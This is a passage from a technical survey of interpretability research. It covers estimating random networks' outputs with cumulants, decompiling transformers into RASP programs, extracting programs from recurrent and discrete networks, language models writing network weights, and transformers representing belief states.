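The exact match is a reason for doubt. A sampled accuracy is only reliable to six decimal places after more than 100 billion runs, so perfect agreement suggests that both figures came from the same runs. The commenter may have sorted the network's observed errors into categories, which is useful but isn't an estimate from the weights. Even a correct figure for one network would not meet the challenge, which requires comparing error and computation across many noisy copies. The challenge therefore appears to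 be open.

### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights is the opposite case, because it has no algorithm to find. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, show how to use the weights of a particular random network to estimate the average of each of its outputs over Gaussian inputs, without running the network. They study MLPs in which every layer is n neurons wide and every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n.

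The method passes a statistical summary of the neurons' activity from layer to layer:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
2. At each matrix multiplication, compute the statistics of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the statistics of the outputs from those of the inputs.
4. After the last layer, read off the means.

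In the first layer, a neuron's weighted sum is exactly Gaussian, with mean 0 and a variance of about 2. After ReLU, the mean is √2/√(2π), or about 0.56. A neuron in the second layer therefore receives an average input of about 0.56 times the sum of its weights. The magnitude of that sum is typically about 1.4, so some neurons receive an average of about 0.8 and others about −0.8, depending on the sign of the sum.

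From the second layer on, the weighted sums are only approximately Gaussian, and they are correlated because they all depend on the same inputs. The method tracks their distribution with cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure departures from one. To carry the cumulants through the ReLU, the method approximates the ReLU with a polynomial series that fits best where the neuron's input is most likely to be.

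Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/n^K in wide networks, where n is the width. In a network 256 neurons wide, each extra order should eventually cut the error by a factor of about 256, but requires much more computation. This only works if cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once get special treatment. The covariance of two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's variance does not, so an approximation that ignores this difference leaves an error that does not shrink with width. When Wu and colleagues removed the special treatment, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

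For networks of width n and fixed depth, the basic version provably matches sampling, reaching a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n²/ε². A faster version takes time proportional to n/ε², which improves on sampling by a factor of n. The proofs assume polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. The tolerance ε can shrink as the network widens, but no faster than some power of 1/n. The faster version also needs ε² to be at most of order 1/n².

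The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide. At that width, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured by running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

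The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a neuron's input exceeds 3 in a network with four hidden layers, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The cumulant method had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

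ARC has similar results for other random problems. According to *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, ARC's methods roughly match or beat sampling at estimating how many solutions a random logical formula has, or how much of a sphere lies on the right side of several random planes. They are further behind on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones (a sum of products like the determinant, but with no minus signs).

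### Depth and training

ARC acknowledges that its methods break down as networks get deeper, even when the weights are random, and in 2026 it ran a prize contest to improve them. The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries were mostly variations on sampling. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance.

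In *predicting a network without running*, the contestant jamesrahenry measured where formulas and sampling break even. Formulas beat sampling up to about 24 layers at a width of 64, and past 48 layers at a width of 1,024. The network shape used in the first phase was almost exactly at the break-even point. Two teams also found that multiplying a formula's answers by about 0.992 cut the error by a factor of three, though nobody could derive the number. This suggests that the formulas miss something systematic about deep networks.

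Cumulant methods are harder to apply to trained networks. They start from a Gaussian approximation and add the lowest-order corrections. This works for random networks because random weights rarely make the higher-order corrections large, but training can make particular ones large. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the problem to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the estimate after each step of training, using "advice" about which corrections have become important.

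ARC has only partial results on this step, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training adjusts only the last set of weights. The AlgZoo networks add a difficulty because they are recurrent, meaning they apply the same weights at every step. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because reusing weights allows far more structure to arise by chance.

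Real data are another obstacle, because the theorems assume a known formula for the inputs and nobody has one for what people type into a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from samples because nothing has shaped them to look good to a network's developers. Training may have shaped the network that way, so the network would still need a mechanistic analysis.

### Prediction without a readable description

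The random networks show that researchers can predict a network's average behaviour without a description of it that a person can read. They cannot say what any individual neuron does in a random network with hundreds of thousands of weights, but they can predict the network's average output more efficiently than by running it. In the 432-weight network, they can say what five of the neurons do but cannot derive the network's accuracy.

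The summary behind this prediction is neither discrete nor compact. For a network 256 neurons wide, the covariances alone take 65,536 entries per layer, as many as the layer has weights. Even the efficient form of the third-order cumulants takes about as much space. These numbers are useful because an algorithm can compute with them without anyone having to understand them individually.

ARC intends the same for trained networks. It expects an explanation to be a formal object that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Christiano's example is a network that plays chess. The explanation should let an estimator predict how often the network wins from a given position with less computation than playing the games, though it would not help anyone teach a person the rules of chess.

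However, an estimate of an average can leave out much of what a readable description provides. The formula for modular addition predicts the runner-up on every input and the effect of deleting a frequency, and the account of permutations shows why the network works on every input.

### Objections to the principle

ARC found a flaw in its first version of the principle. The explanation could contain just the network's average output, and the estimator could return that number without any account of how the network produces it. The final version therefore includes the context c. The estimator has to answer a randomly chosen question about the network, and an explanation no longer than the weights is too short to list all the answers. ARC does not require the estimator to be right for every context, since a context could encode an arbitrary program that the explanation doesn't cover.

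A related objection is that the estimator has to assume the explanation is correct. A wrong explanation can therefore produce a wrong estimate, whereas in the proofs of Gross and colleagues it can only weaken the bound. ARC accepts this and replies with the "train and explain" version of the principle, in which a second algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error condition then applies to the average over training runs, so an algorithm that regularly produced false explanations would fail it.

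ARC also argues that some true explanations cannot be checked quickly. Suppose training tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average. Someone who observed the training would know that the network is a fluke but could not prove it from the weights. Allowing enough time to check would multiply the running time by the number of weights, which ARC considers too slow. This argument is reasonable for average accuracy, but it leaves the principle with no guarantee about any one network.

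Finding the explanation may also be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC again proposes watching the training and recording structure as it forms.

The main uncertainty is whether this is feasible. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that the explanation can be found without much more difficulty than the phenomenon itself. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. The evidence so far comes mostly from random problems, which have no structure to explain. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not yet fully understand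 a single non-trivial case of feeding structure into an estimator, and calls continued failure to find one "a huge red flag".

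## Programs recovered from network weights

People have worked out most of the descriptions so far by hand, one network at a time. Several methods now automate this work, taking a network's weights and returning a program. The program's length depends a good deal on the language it is written in.

### A language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Every variable is a sequence with one value per position. Element-wise operations change each value separately and correspond to MLP layers. Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head. Select marks the positions that each position reads from, and aggregate averages the values there. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

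This program reverses a string:

```
opposite = length - indices - 1
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==)
reverse  = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the string "hey", the indices are 0, 1 and 2 and the length is 3, so the first line gives 2, 1 and 0. The second line makes position 0 read from position 2, position 1 from itself, and position 2 from position 0. The third line copies the tokens from those positions, giving "yeh".

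RASP programs count by averaging. To find the length of "hey", a program puts a 1 at the first position and a 0 at the others, averages them to get 1/3, and takes the inverse to get 3. Later versions of RASP let each position read only from itself and earlier positions, as in language models.

*Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. A transformer can therefore contain such a program, but this leaves open whether ordinary training ever produces one.

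### Short programs and longer inputs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used RASP to predict length generalization, which is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training. One task was counting from one number to another, as in 2, 3, 4, 5. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost always right on sequences of 100. Transformers trained on ordinary addition or parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s) usually fail on longer inputs.

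They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A short program does the task in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The third condition would fail if, for instance, every training example counted from 2 to 5, because "output 2, 3, 4, 5" would be a shorter program. The conjecture matched the results on the tasks tested. Networks generalised much better on addition and parity when the tasks were reformatted so that short programs existed.

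*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a version of the conjecture for C-RASP, a dialect built around counting. The proof assumes an idealised kind of learning. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that it concerns a series of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that converge on one algorithm. The proof doesn't guarantee that ordinary training of a single network will converge in this way.

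The conjecture also doesn't cover how a network works internally. Zhou and colleagues say that RASP-L is a tool for predicting behaviour and that trained weights need not resemble the compiled program, so a network could generalise as predicted and still work in some other way.

### From sixteen million lines to three

To find out whether trained networks contain such programs, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers and converted them into a dialect of RASP (*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, 2026).

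The method starts by rewriting the whole network as a program. The vector at each position begins as the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention head compares pairs of vectors, so its scores split into four tables (token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position). Each table becomes a line of the program, as does each part the head passes on. A network with one layer and one head takes 13 lines.

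Deeper networks take far more lines, because each layer compares everything that earlier layers produced. With four heads per layer, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so there are 2,000 after three layers. Each of the four heads in the fourth layer then compares 2,000 variables with 2,000 others, which takes 16 million lines for the four heads together. The complete program has 16,201,616 lines, several times the number of weights in the network (about 3 million, assuming the usual GPT-2 proportions).

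The translation is exact only under an assumption about layer normalisation. This step subtracts the average of a vector's entries and then divides by their standard deviation, so the effect of each part of the vector depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed number can replace the standard deviation with almost no effect on the network's behaviour. They cite evidence that language models can be fine-tuned to satisfy this assumption with little loss of performance.

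The next step is pruning by intervention, which replaces inputs to operations with constants wherever this barely changes the network's predictions. The method trains an adjustable gate for every connection and penalizes each connection it keeps. It prunes whole heads and layers first, then individual paths and pairs of variables, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines.

Finally, the method tries to replace the learned tables and functions with simple operations from a library, such as "select the positions where the key equals the query" or "keep only the largest entry". If no library operation fits a table, it looks for a sparse table of whole numbers.

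Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. The two match on an input if they make the same prediction at every position that requires one. The network was trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, so the program also has to reproduce the network's behavior on longer inputs, including its mistakes.

The experiments used 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule. For each language, the network had to predict which symbols could come next in a string. The table counts a task as generalising if at least one network generalised on it.

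| | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

In the main experiments, no network that failed to generalise could be decompiled, even on tasks where another network succeeded. But when Huang and colleagues retrained networks with other random seeds, at least three networks that failed to generalise could be decompiled, and three that generalised could not.

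### What the programs do

The program that shrank from 16,201,616 lines to 3 finds the most frequent symbol in a string. It represents each symbol as a list with a single 1 and averages the lists, which gives each symbol's share of the string. It uses these shares as logits and predicts the symbol with the highest one. For "abbc", leaving aside the markers at the start and end, the shares of "a", "b" and "c" are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so it predicts "b". The program from a one-layer network for the same task shrank from 56 lines to three lines equivalent to the first program, and all ten networks trained with different seeds gave the same program.

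The final length is the impressive part of this result, because the initial length depends only on the number of layers and heads. An untrained network of the same shape would also start at 16,201,616 lines.

Another program copies a list in which no number repeats. It first labels each position with the number before it. It then finds the position whose label equals the current number and outputs the number there. When copying 14, 23, 6, for example, the program has just written 23, so it finds the position labelled 23, which holds 6, and writes 6. This mechanism is called an induction head, and researchers had already found it in large language models. Here, the method recovered it without being given the mechanism to search for.

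A network for nested brackets has to track how many are open, but its attention head can only compute averages. It can recover the count from these averages because the start marker occurs exactly once. After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the marker makes up 1/5 of the tokens, opening brackets 3/5 and closing brackets 1/5. The opening share exceeds the closing share by 2/5, which is twice the marker's share, so two brackets are open. In the language with at most four open brackets, the program allows another opening bracket only if fewer than four are open.

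### What 90% agreement leaves open

Agreement on 90% of samples is not equivalence, and one of the formal languages shows how little we can learn from random samples. This language contains the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0, so the network has to remember the most recent 0 or 1 while ignoring any number of 2s after it. The network classified every sampled string correctly, including the longest.

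Yet *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that transformers make persistent errors on an equivalent task, as the theory predicts for tasks that C-RASP cannot express. Huang and colleagues suspect that their test strings were too easy. If all three symbols are equally likely, a string ends in twenty 2s only about once in 3.5 billion samples. The network's perfect score would have hidden the problem, but their method failed to decompile the network, which fits the theory.

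The recovered programs are also only partly discrete. Library operations replaced 34% of the tables that select positions, 30% of those that produce logits, and 19% of the MLP functions. The rest are tables of numbers or learned functions, which a person has to interpret by looking at plots or sample inputs. In the program for sorting a list, an attention head attends to numbers larger than the current one, mostly to the smallest. A learned function then picks the number that received the most attention. Its behaviour on a dozen sample inputs is easy to understand, but the program still contains the learned function rather than a library operation.

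Even the library operations work on real-valued averages. Huang and colleagues prove that their dialect is equivalent to C-RASP, which uses only counts and yes/no values, if one rounds every result, leaves out positions and restricts the numbers in the tables. The theorem shows that some programs have a discrete version, but it doesn't show that rounding would preserve a particular network's answers.

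A failed decompilation is weak evidence that no program exists. The method succeeded on nested brackets with at most two, four or twelve open at once, but failed with at most three, although that network was right on every test. It also succeeded on strings of a's of even length but failed when the length had to be a multiple of four. All these tasks have short rules. Both failures came from layer normalisation, which the method could not replace with a fixed scale. The networks may use layer normalisation in some essential way, or they may contain a short program that this method cannot express.

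Decompilation may also fail because the program has to match the network's mistakes on long inputs. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on much longer inputs. When the program only had to match the network on inputs of up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six, but still not the other three. The three that they decompiled apparently have a short description that holds for the inputs they were trained on but not for longer ones.

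Some evidence suggests that the failures reflect real complexity. Most of the networks that failed still needed many of their connections even when Huang and colleagues left layer normalisation in place. But some of them had not learned their tasks. The addition network was right on only 50% of inputs of the length it was trained on, and one of the formal-language networks on 68%. Networks like these unsurprisingly lack a neat program, and they provide little evidence about networks that perform well without generalising.

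### Networks chosen or built to yield programs

Recurrent networks are easier to turn into programs because a single hidden state holds everything they carry from one step to the next. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that extracts Python programs from these networks. For each task, MIPS searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. It then looks for clusters or a regular grid among the hidden states, represents the states as bits or whole numbers, and searches for the shortest formula that updates them.

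In a network trained to add binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, and there are only 24 ways to match them to the bit patterns 00, 01, 10 and 11, so MIPS tried them all and kept the one that gave the shortest program. The two bits were the current digit of the answer and the carry. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the program starts on the right with 1 + 1, writes 0 and carries 1. It then adds 1 + 0 and the carry, writes 0 and carries 1. The last carry becomes the leading digit, so the answer is 100, or 4.

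Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a program verification tool, to prove that this program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof does not cover the network, whose states lie close to the four cluster centres but not exactly on them. Extending the proof to the network would also require a bound on how far the states can drift from the centres on any input, and nobody has proved one.

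MIPS found fully accurate programs for 32 of 62 tasks that the networks had learned perfectly. It failed on some tasks because noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the table it uses to derive formulas. It also failed on tasks such as finding the most frequent number in a list, because the networks tracked the counts with continuous quantities.

These results are almost the reverse of those for transformers. A recurrent network can compute parity by storing one bit and flipping it whenever a 1 arrives, and MIPS recovered a program for this task. The transformers that Huang and colleagues studied failed on parity, one of the finite-state tasks that are also hard for transformers in theory. Those transformers easily found the most frequent symbol, because attention already computes averages. A description that is short for one architecture may therefore be long for another.

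Researchers can also restrict a network during training so that its program is easy to read, much as some train language models with mostly zero weights. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, January 2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer, which avoids superposition by keeping every intermediate result as a separate number instead of adding them into a shared vector. At first the network can blend many choices, but training gradually forces it to settle on specific ones. By the end, each attention head reads from a single position, and each small MLP takes only two numbers as input.

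The program is then extracted piece by piece. Statistical tests identify what each head does, such as "read the previous number" or "read the largest of the last few". A formula search does the same for each MLP. In a network that computes the parity of the last two bits, the extracted code contains coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.41. If the current bit is x and the previous one is p, multiplying everything out gives

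0.99x + 0.99p − 2.00xp + 0.01

This is very close to x + p − 2xp, which equals 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. So even a network built to be discrete performs this logical operation with real-valued arithmetic, and the formula becomes a discrete rule only after someone rounds its coefficients.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot handle. But the set of tasks favours the method, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search cannot express. They note that the restrictions limit what a network can do, since combining information from many positions may require more layers as the input gets longer.

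The restrictions also affect which program the network learns. Networks trained to output the larger of the last two numbers usually computed it with an MLP. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to copy the larger number directly. Both programs are correct, so the task alone does not determine which one the network learns.

### Weights written by language models

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to write the weights of small networks that play video games, without training them (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, November 2026). In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and break bricks. Astra's network for a miniature version scored 517, while a network of the same shape trained for 500 million steps scored 25.

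Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra had not memorised a network, they also asked it for networks that play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game. These networks averaged 515, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version. The researchers think the trained network was a weak baseline, since others have reported a score of 679 for a well-tuned one, though possibly under different conditions.

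The written networks look very different from the trained one. The table includes a network by Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model.

| Breakout network | Weights that are not zero | Median size of these | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

Astra's network uses 815 of its 20,486 weights and only 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer. Two of these neurons track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Its weights are so large that its neurons act as on/off switches. The network ignores the bricks.

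Goworek and colleagues separately asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate this network back into Python without running it, using only its weights, its architecture and a description of the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and scored the same average of 502.9 over 1,000 games. This agreement is much stronger than the 90% that Huang and colleagues required, although it too was tested, not proved. The two models also translated written networks that play badly, and the resulting programs reproduced their flaws.

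These translations succeed because the language models first designed a strategy and then encoded it in weights, so the networks were programs from the start. Consistent with this, earlier models could write good Python programs for the games about a generation before they could write good networks. A perfect translation of a network written this way is therefore not evidence that trained networks have equally short descriptions, but it does show that a network with this architecture can hold a compact discrete program.

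The number of nonzero weights is not a reliable sign of whether a network has a short program either. Huang and colleagues trained their transformers in the ordinary way, and some still reduced to three-line programs. In the MIPS experiments, the first program extracted from a network that adds the last five numbers was full of constants such as 198 and 483. After MIPS simplified the weights without changing the network's behaviour, the program just stored five numbers and added them. Dense weights can encode a short program in awkward coordinates, and much of the work of recovering the program is finding better coordinates.

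Language models have so far recovered much less from trained networks. Given only the weights of networks trained on four familiar games, Astra named the right game every time. With three new games, it worked out where objects appear on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a target. A person can also see the positions in a simple heatmap of the first layer. The rules depend on how the layers work together, and a program would have to describe that interaction.

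Breakout may be unusually easy to turn into a program, because following the ball is a good strategy. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious short program. Its networks were right 50% of the time on average, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape. Astra had no access to the images, so their low accuracy does not show that a short program is impossible. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit is right 82% of the time. This method uses 7,840 numbers, compared with about 26,500 weights in the trained network, but it is a continuous description, not a discrete one.

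## Tracking hidden states

Recurrent networks can learn the one-bit method for parity, which is a finite-state machine. Such a machine is compact and discrete because it consists of a list of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. A transformer processes all positions at once, so it would need about 100 layers to follow the machine step by step through 100 symbols.

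### Shortcuts

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can track a finite-state machine with far fewer layers than there are input symbols. Each symbol has a fixed effect on the machine's state, such as "flip" or "leave alone", and the layers can combine these effects without first computing the state. The first layer combines neighbouring effects into pairs, the next combines pairs into fours, and so on, so seven layers are enough for 128 symbols.

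Some machines have even shallower shortcuts. A single layer is enough for parity. An attention head averages the symbols, which gives the number of 1s, and the MLP computes whether that number is odd. The required depth also stays constant for any machine built from simple memory cells and counters that wrap around. But for networks of reasonable width, tracking a chain of permutations of five objects requires depth that grows with the length of the chain, unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, and theorists expect them to differ.

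Liu and colleagues trained transformers to imitate 19 machines on strings of 100 symbols. With enough layers, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate for every machine. But the networks trained on parity made many more errors when the test strings had an unusual number of 1s. This suggests that they count the 1s and have learned which counts are odd, at least for the counts common in training. If so, the one-bit parity machine describes their behaviour on typical strings but is not faithful to their computation, because it does not keep a count.

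### Two ways to follow a chain of permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for such shortcuts in language models, mainly a 160-million-weight model called Pythia. They trained the models on chains of 100 permutations of three or five objects, with the task of giving the arrangement after every step. The models learned one of two mechanisms:

- **Associative:** the model combines neighbouring permutations into pairs, then fours, and so on.
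- **Parity-associative:** early layers work out whether the whole chain amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the arrangements. The model finds the rest of the answer by combining permutations as in the associative mechanism.

To tell associative models from parity-associative ones, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a chain, which changed the final answer. At one layer, they restored the original activations at every position up to a chosen point. If this brought back the original answer, the model was still using information from those positions. In associative models, the number of early positions that no longer mattered grew exponentially from layer to layer. Parity-associative models also had a middle zone where the restoration recovered part of the answer but not its parity, because the parity had already reached the last position.

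Other tests gave the same grouping. Only the parity-associative models had early layers from which a linear readout could recover the parity, and only they had attention heads that picked out the odd permutations. On chains longer than those in training, these models still got the parity right at some lengths where they got the arrangement wrong. The associative models began to get both wrong at the same length.

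Even the order of the training data could determine which mechanism a model learned. Li and colleagues caution that each mechanism implies these signs, but a model could show them without using that mechanism. Their account describes a discrete program for choosing which permutations to combine and when, but it does not explain how the model combines two of them. Researchers investigated that step separately, in small networks that compose a single pair of permutations.

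Larger models still struggle with such tasks. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides them into four levels of difficulty. At the third level, a variable's new value can depend on its old one, as in x = 1 − x, a form of parity. None of the pretrained models tested, including closed frontier models, solved this level robustly, although a finite-state machine can solve each task exactly.

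### Updating a belief

In these tasks, the input determines the state. In a hidden Markov model, the state changes at random, and an observer sees only symbols that give partial information about it. The best the observer can do is keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each state.

The Mess3 process has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step in the version used below, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol that matches its state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

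Bayes' rule gives the new belief η′ after a symbol x:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with no information, so η = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and sees A and then B.

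1. **A:** a possible move leaves equal probabilities equal. Multiplying by the chance of an A from each state and rescaling gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).
2. **B:** after a possible move, state 1 has probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725, and the others have 0.11375 each. Multiplying by the chance of a B from each state gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. Dividing by their sum, 0.1632, gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

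Seeing B and then A would give (0.593, 0.355, 0.052), so the order matters.

No finite machine can reproduce these beliefs exactly. In a run of As, the probability of state 1 rises from 0.850 to 0.975, then to 0.988, approaching but never reaching a limit of about 0.989. Each of these beliefs gives a slightly different chance that the next symbol is A. A machine with finitely many states must eventually be in the same state for two different beliefs, so at least one of its predictions will be slightly wrong.

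The full set of beliefs is a fractal. The beliefs possible just after an A form a smaller, distorted copy of the whole set, and so do those after a B or a C. Each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on without end.

According to *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), the states of the smallest optimal predictor can form a finite, fractal or continuous set, depending on the process. The set is finite for a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. This process has five hidden states, and an observer can hold 36 different beliefs about which one it is in, so a machine with 36 states can predict it perfectly.

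### A fractal in the residual stream

The three probabilities sum to 1, so each belief about Mess3 is a point in a triangle with one corner per state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for this triangle in a transformer they had trained only to predict the next symbol of Mess3 (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024). The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers.

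They ran the network on every possible input of up to ten symbols and used linear regression to fit a map b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the vector at the end of the residual stream, b is the correct belief, and W and c are a fitted matrix and vector. The mapped points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of roughly 0.02.

A flexible enough map might produce the pattern by itself, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. The pattern was less clear earlier in training and emerged gradually. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

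The process with 36 beliefs can test whether the map recovers only the network's next-symbol predictions, because many of its beliefs imply the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) but not distances between the next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). This pattern appeared only when the regression used all layers together, which makes sense because the last layer can discard distinctions that do not affect the next symbol.

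Training produced the linear representation of beliefs, although the task does not require it. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the 36-belief task without representing the beliefs linearly.

### What attention can compute

Bayes' rule updates the belief one symbol at a time, whereas an attention head adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows that the head in a one-layer transformer starts from the average belief and adds a correction for each symbol. Each correction is the change in belief that the symbol would produce if it were the only one seen, reduced by a constant factor for every step since.

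In one of the processes they studied, the state persists with probability 0.7 and emits its most likely symbol with probability 0.6, so the factor is 0.55. The table shows the calculation for A followed by B.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Correction for A, one step back | +0.147 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| Correction for B | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.133 |
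| Sum | 0.347 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
| Exact belief | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

In the trained networks, attention decreased with distance at the predicted rate and hardly depended on the symbols. Just after attention, the activations formed a different fractal from the exact one, as the sum predicts. The MLP layer then transformed this fractal into roughly the exact one, but Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for this step.

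The sum describes the networks best when the favoured symbol has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. For the sharper version of Mess3 in the worked example, the sum after A and B would give state 3 a probability of −0.14, so the network would need a larger correction.

The theory also predicts when one head is not enough. If the state persists less than a third of the time, the factor is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. One head cannot produce this alternation because attention shares cannot be negative. Networks with one head represented the beliefs poorly in this case, and adding a second head, which pushes in the opposite direction, fixed this.

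### The price of discreteness

One can make the belief discrete by rounding its probabilities to a grid with steps of 0.01. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the grid has about 5,000 usable cells for three states and about four trillion for ten. A full machine would also need a next cell for every combination of cell and symbol.

The update formula is one line in both cases. It requires the process's probabilities, but a process with ten states has only 100 of these per symbol, and for Mess3 two numbers determine them all. The continuous description is therefore far shorter than a discrete one of similar accuracy.

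Keeping only the last few symbols also gives a finite machine, but a window of ten Mess3 symbols has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible contents. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) analyses a transformer that combines a limited window with rounding. It divides the transformer's error into parts due to the limited window, the rounding, the limited training data and the limits of the architecture. The part due to the window shrinks exponentially as the window grows, provided the influence of past symbols fades quickly enough.

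A discrete description needs far fewer cells if the hidden state splits into independent parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes, merging the processes' outputs into one of 432 symbols. A joint belief about all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only two each, or 10 in total. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance. Five grids of 10,000 cells each could therefore replace one grid in 242 dimensions.

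When noise made the five beliefs depend on each other, this split was no longer quite correct. The networks still learned separate beliefs first, which made them somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions later if the noise was strong.

A much coarser machine can sometimes be useful. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states, sorted the transformers' activations into four clusters and treated the clusters as the states of a machine. The table shows how far the machine's transition probabilities were from the true ones, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.

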